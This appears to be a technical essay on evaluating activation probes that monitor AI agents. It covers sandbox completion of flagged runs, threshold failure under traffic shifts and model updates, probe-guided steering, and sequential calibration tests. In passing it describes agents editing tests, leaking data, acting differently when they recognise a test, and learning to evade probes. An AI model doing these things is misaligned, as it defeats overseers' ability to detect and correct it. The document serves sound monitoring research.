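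The estimate is unbiased only if every flagged run has a known, nonzero chance of being allowed to finish. Picking the most interesting cases by hand breaks this condition. But evaluators can give some runs a higher chance, such as those with forecasts near the threshold, as long as they record that chance.

Payment companies have used randomness for the same purpose. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat describes how Stripe can evaluate its fraud models correctly by letting through a random sample of the payments they would block. A fraudulent payment costs a limited amount of money, but letting an agent delete a database to test a forecast would be hard to justify, so a safety team needs the sandbox.

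Some alarms interrupt an agent without ending its run, for example by asking it to explain itself, and each interruption can change what the agent does next. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) notes that if an alert can occur or not at each of t moments, there are 2^t possible alert histories, or 1,024 for ten moments, and concludes that past data are largely inadequate for evaluating such a system. For an agent, the evaluator can instead choose whole tasks at random and run them in the sandbox with the alarms off from the start.

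The evaluator also needs the weights when retraining the probe. If the operator records stopped runs as harmless, a new probe will learn that very hard tasks are safe. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this danger in medicine, where a model retrained on patients whom an intervention helped can underestimate the risk for patients who don't receive it. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites work showing the opposite error, in which over-reliance on a model's predictions raises its false positive rate if the model later trains on the cases it classified.

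### What a sandbox may miss

A sandbox can reproduce files and tools more easily than the people and outside systems a live agent deals with. A live agent may receive a reply from a colleague, find that a web page has changed, or wait hours for a payment to clear. If the sandbox blocks the internet, an agent that would have leaked data may fail to connect, and the judge will record the run as harmless.

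The model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, lists this as one way AI systems may become harder to audit.

An evaluator can partly check the sandbox with runs that raised no alarm and finished normally. The evaluator restores a random sample of these runs to an earlier point, completes them in the sandbox, and compares how often the behavior appears there and in the original runs. A clear difference shows that the sandbox changes behavior. Similar rates are weaker evidence that it doesn't, because flagged runs may depend on the outside contacts that the sandbox lacks.

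### When the traffic changes

A threshold can fail even if the probe and the language model stay the same. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They set the threshold for one detector, a linear probe, to give a 5% false alarm rate on 200 curated harmless instructions. They then applied that threshold to harmless prompts from two collections of real chats, ToxicChat and WildChat.

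| Language model | False alarms, ToxicChat | False alarms, WildChat | Attacks detected | Attacks detected with a threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Setting the threshold on separate ToxicChat prompts brought the false alarm rate back to about 3% to 5%, but the probe then caught far fewer attacks. The detection rates are averages over twelve kinds of attack, and with Llama-2 and the new threshold, the probe caught only 0.2% of one kind.

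Chance can't explain most of the excess, since a threshold based on 200 prompts should rarely give a rate above 9%. The curated prompts probably made the problem worse. They came from a collection that also supplied some of the probe's harmless training examples, so they received unusually low scores. But two other detectors, one based on gradients and one based on how surprising the text is, also exceeded 5% on ToxicChat with all four models.

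Calibration can fail in the same way in the test-editing example. Probe F forecasts 0.8 for all very hard tasks, which is right only while B1 and B2 are equally common. If B1 becomes three times as common as B2, the behavior will occur in 70% of those tasks, even though the agent behaves as before on every prompt. A probe that misses differences between prompts can therefore lose its calibration whenever the mix of prompts changes.

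A certified threshold offers some protection. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of setting an alarm threshold for probes trained on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The comparison used 14 experiments, each with a different division of the data. A simple method that always returns a threshold met its false alarm target in 57% to 71% of the experiments on tasks like those used to set the threshold, but in at most 21% on unseen tasks.

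The certified method gives a threshold only if it can show with 90% confidence that the threshold meets two limits, one on false alarms and one on failures that the probe doesn't catch in time. Otherwise it abstains, which it did in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments for most targets. When it gave a threshold, the false alarm rate met the target in every experiment on familiar tasks and in 40% to 86% of experiments on unseen tasks.

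That comparison favors the certified method because it counts only the experiments in which the method didn't abstain, and those were probably the easier ones. Podolinsky and colleagues describe the percentages as trends rather than precise rates. No method had a guarantee on unseen tasks. Abstaining is still useful because the operator learns before deployment that the probe can't meet the requirements.

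### When the language model changes

A probe reads the activations of one model, and updating the model can change them. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models, then updated the models without changing the probes. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training, did so in 43% to 54%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference, with losses of roughly 0.08 to 0.10 on Qwen2.5-3B after fine-tuning for refusals.

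The updated models usually still held the information. Probes that Duan retrained on the new activations regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through both versions of the model and fits a formula that maps the new activations back to the old ones. With this mapping, the old probe recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or reached an AUROC above 0.70 in all 111 cases that needed repair.

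However, the old threshold can fail even when the AUROC is good. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes whose thresholds had a 1% false alarm rate before an update. In 10 of 18 tests the rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in those tests, and none of the probes needed repair by Duan's criteria.

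Shire and Kim restored the false alarm rate by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and setting a new threshold. This needs no new labels, but it may not restore the detection rate, which fell from 71% to 63% in one test. Mapping the activations back was less reliable. It left the false alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one kind of formula, and in 13 of the 27 with another.

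Both studies used monitors that classify prompts, so the old labels were still correct after the update. Verifying a probe that forecasts behavior takes more work, because fine-tuning may change how often the agent edits tests. The evaluator has to rerun the prompts and judge the new runs before assessing the probe's calibration.

### When the forecast becomes a target

Developers can also use a probe to change what the model does. Kortukov and colleagues built a steering method that writes an answer one sentence at a time. The language model produces ten candidates for each sentence, and the method keeps the one for which a probe forecasts the highest or lowest chance of a behavior. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, steering reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 69.7% to 13.8%. With gpt-oss-20b, it reduced the share of wealth-seeking answers only from 7.7% to 6.3%.

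Calibration results from ordinary runs no longer apply to a model steered this way, because choosing the candidate with the lowest forecast favors candidates whose risk the probe underestimates. Suppose ten candidates each lead to the behavior with probability 0.5, and the probe's forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the lowest forecast will be about 0.35, so the probe will understate the chosen candidate's risk by about 0.15, even if its forecasts are right on average over all ten.

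The probe's forecasts can also err in the other direction. The probe was trained to predict what happens when the model continues freely, but under steering, later sentences go through the same selection. If that selection makes the behavior less frequent, the true frequency will be lower than a forecast made early in the answer. The two errors may partly cancel, but we can't tell by how much from the old data.

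The evaluator therefore has to collect new runs with the selection switched on, judge their outcomes, and calibrate the probe on those runs. A low average forecast isn't evidence that steering worked, since the method chose sentences that lower the forecast. The same applies if developers use the probe's score as a reward in training. A model could also learn to evade the probe deliberately, and then even a long record of accurate forecasts would offer little assurance.

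### Checking as often as you like

An operator who watches a monitor for such changes will want to test it repeatedly. With an ordinary test at the 5% level and fresh data every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Some newer tests stay valid no matter how often the operator checks the results.

A probe that is already in use can be tested with a series of bets against the claim that it is calibrated. Suppose the probe forecasts 0.1 and the bettor suspects the true probability is 0.2. The bettor starts with 1 unit. Each time the behavior occurs, the stake doubles (0.2/0.1 = 2), and each time it doesn't, the stake shrinks to 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 of its previous value. If 0.1 is correct, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.8/0.9) = 1, so the bettor expects no profit.

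By Ville's inequality, a bettor who starts with 1 unit and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore check the bettor's total after every run and raise an alarm if it reaches 20. Probe S forecasts 0.1 for group A2 when it should forecast 0.2, and reaching 20 would take roughly 70 runs from that group. The bettor has to choose each bet before seeing the outcome, but can split the stake among bets on several suspected errors.

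*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) mentions tests of this kind for yes-or-no forecasts in lending. The same tests work unchanged for probes if the operator feeds in unflagged runs and a random share of flagged ones. The operator doesn't need weights, because each bet concerns a single forecast and its outcome.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduces PITMonitor, which tests for change instead. It tracks the probability integral transform, the position of each outcome within its forecast distribution, and ranks each new value among all the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The test works as a series of bets that new ranks will fall where recent ones have clustered, with the initial stake divided among all the times at which a change could have begun. To keep the chance of a false alarm within 5% over an unlimited period, PITMonitor raises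 an alarm when the total reaches 20 times the initial stake.

Farran tested it on artificial data with a change after 2,500 cases. It raised a false alarm before the change in 3.8% of trials and detected the change in the rest. The average delay was 77 cases for a sudden change and 189 for a gradual one, but 1,919 for a change that at first affected only some inputs. An older method, ADWIN, had average delays of 27, 27 and 115 cases and fewer false alarms, but it has no guarantee for indefinite use. Four other common detectors raised false alarms in over 90% of trials.

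PITMonitor doesn't test whether a probe was calibrated in the first place. Probe S could keep making the same errors forever without raising an alarm, as long as the mix of tasks also stayed the same. An alarm also doesn't show whether the probe has become worse or better, although a histogram of the values after the alarm can help. PITMonitor becomes less sensitive after a long stable period, and its guarantee assumes that cases are independent, which repeated runs of one prompt are not.

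Such a test can also fail to detect miscalibration. In a simulated robot example in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026), a similar test raised an alarm in only 9 of 20 trials with a large change.

An alarm also doesn't show what caused it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in prompts, the model, its tools, user feedback and refusal policy as possible causes. The judge may have changed too. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, recommends keeping a fixed set of examples with human labels and regularly having the current judge score them again. Changes in the monitored system can't affect these examples, so a shift in their scores suggests that the judge changed. In Li's tests, this method detected a switch to a different version of the judge in all 60 trials and never attributed it to the monitored system.

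### When to recalibrate and when to retrain

After an alarm, the evaluator should split the weighted Brier score of recent runs into miscalibration and resolution. If only miscalibration has worsened, refitting the two-number recalibration formula on recent runs is usually enough. An operator who uses only a threshold can set a new one using recent harmless cases.

Recalibration cannot fix a fall in resolution. Suppose an update leaves Probe S unable to separate B1 from B2. Its resolution drops from 0.1475 to 0.1275, and no recalibration can bring its Brier score below 0.12, although the best possible score is still 0.10. Duan's order of repairs makes sense here, with the activations mapped back to the old model first and the probe retrained on new labels only if that fails. Even if the mapping works, the threshold needs to be checked again.

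The operator should run these checks after fine-tuning the model or deciding to select outputs by the probe's score, without waiting for an alarm. A sequential test may need hundreds of runs to detect a problem that the operator could have expected from the start. After any repair, the operator must restart the test at 1 unit, because the earlier results came from a different monitor.
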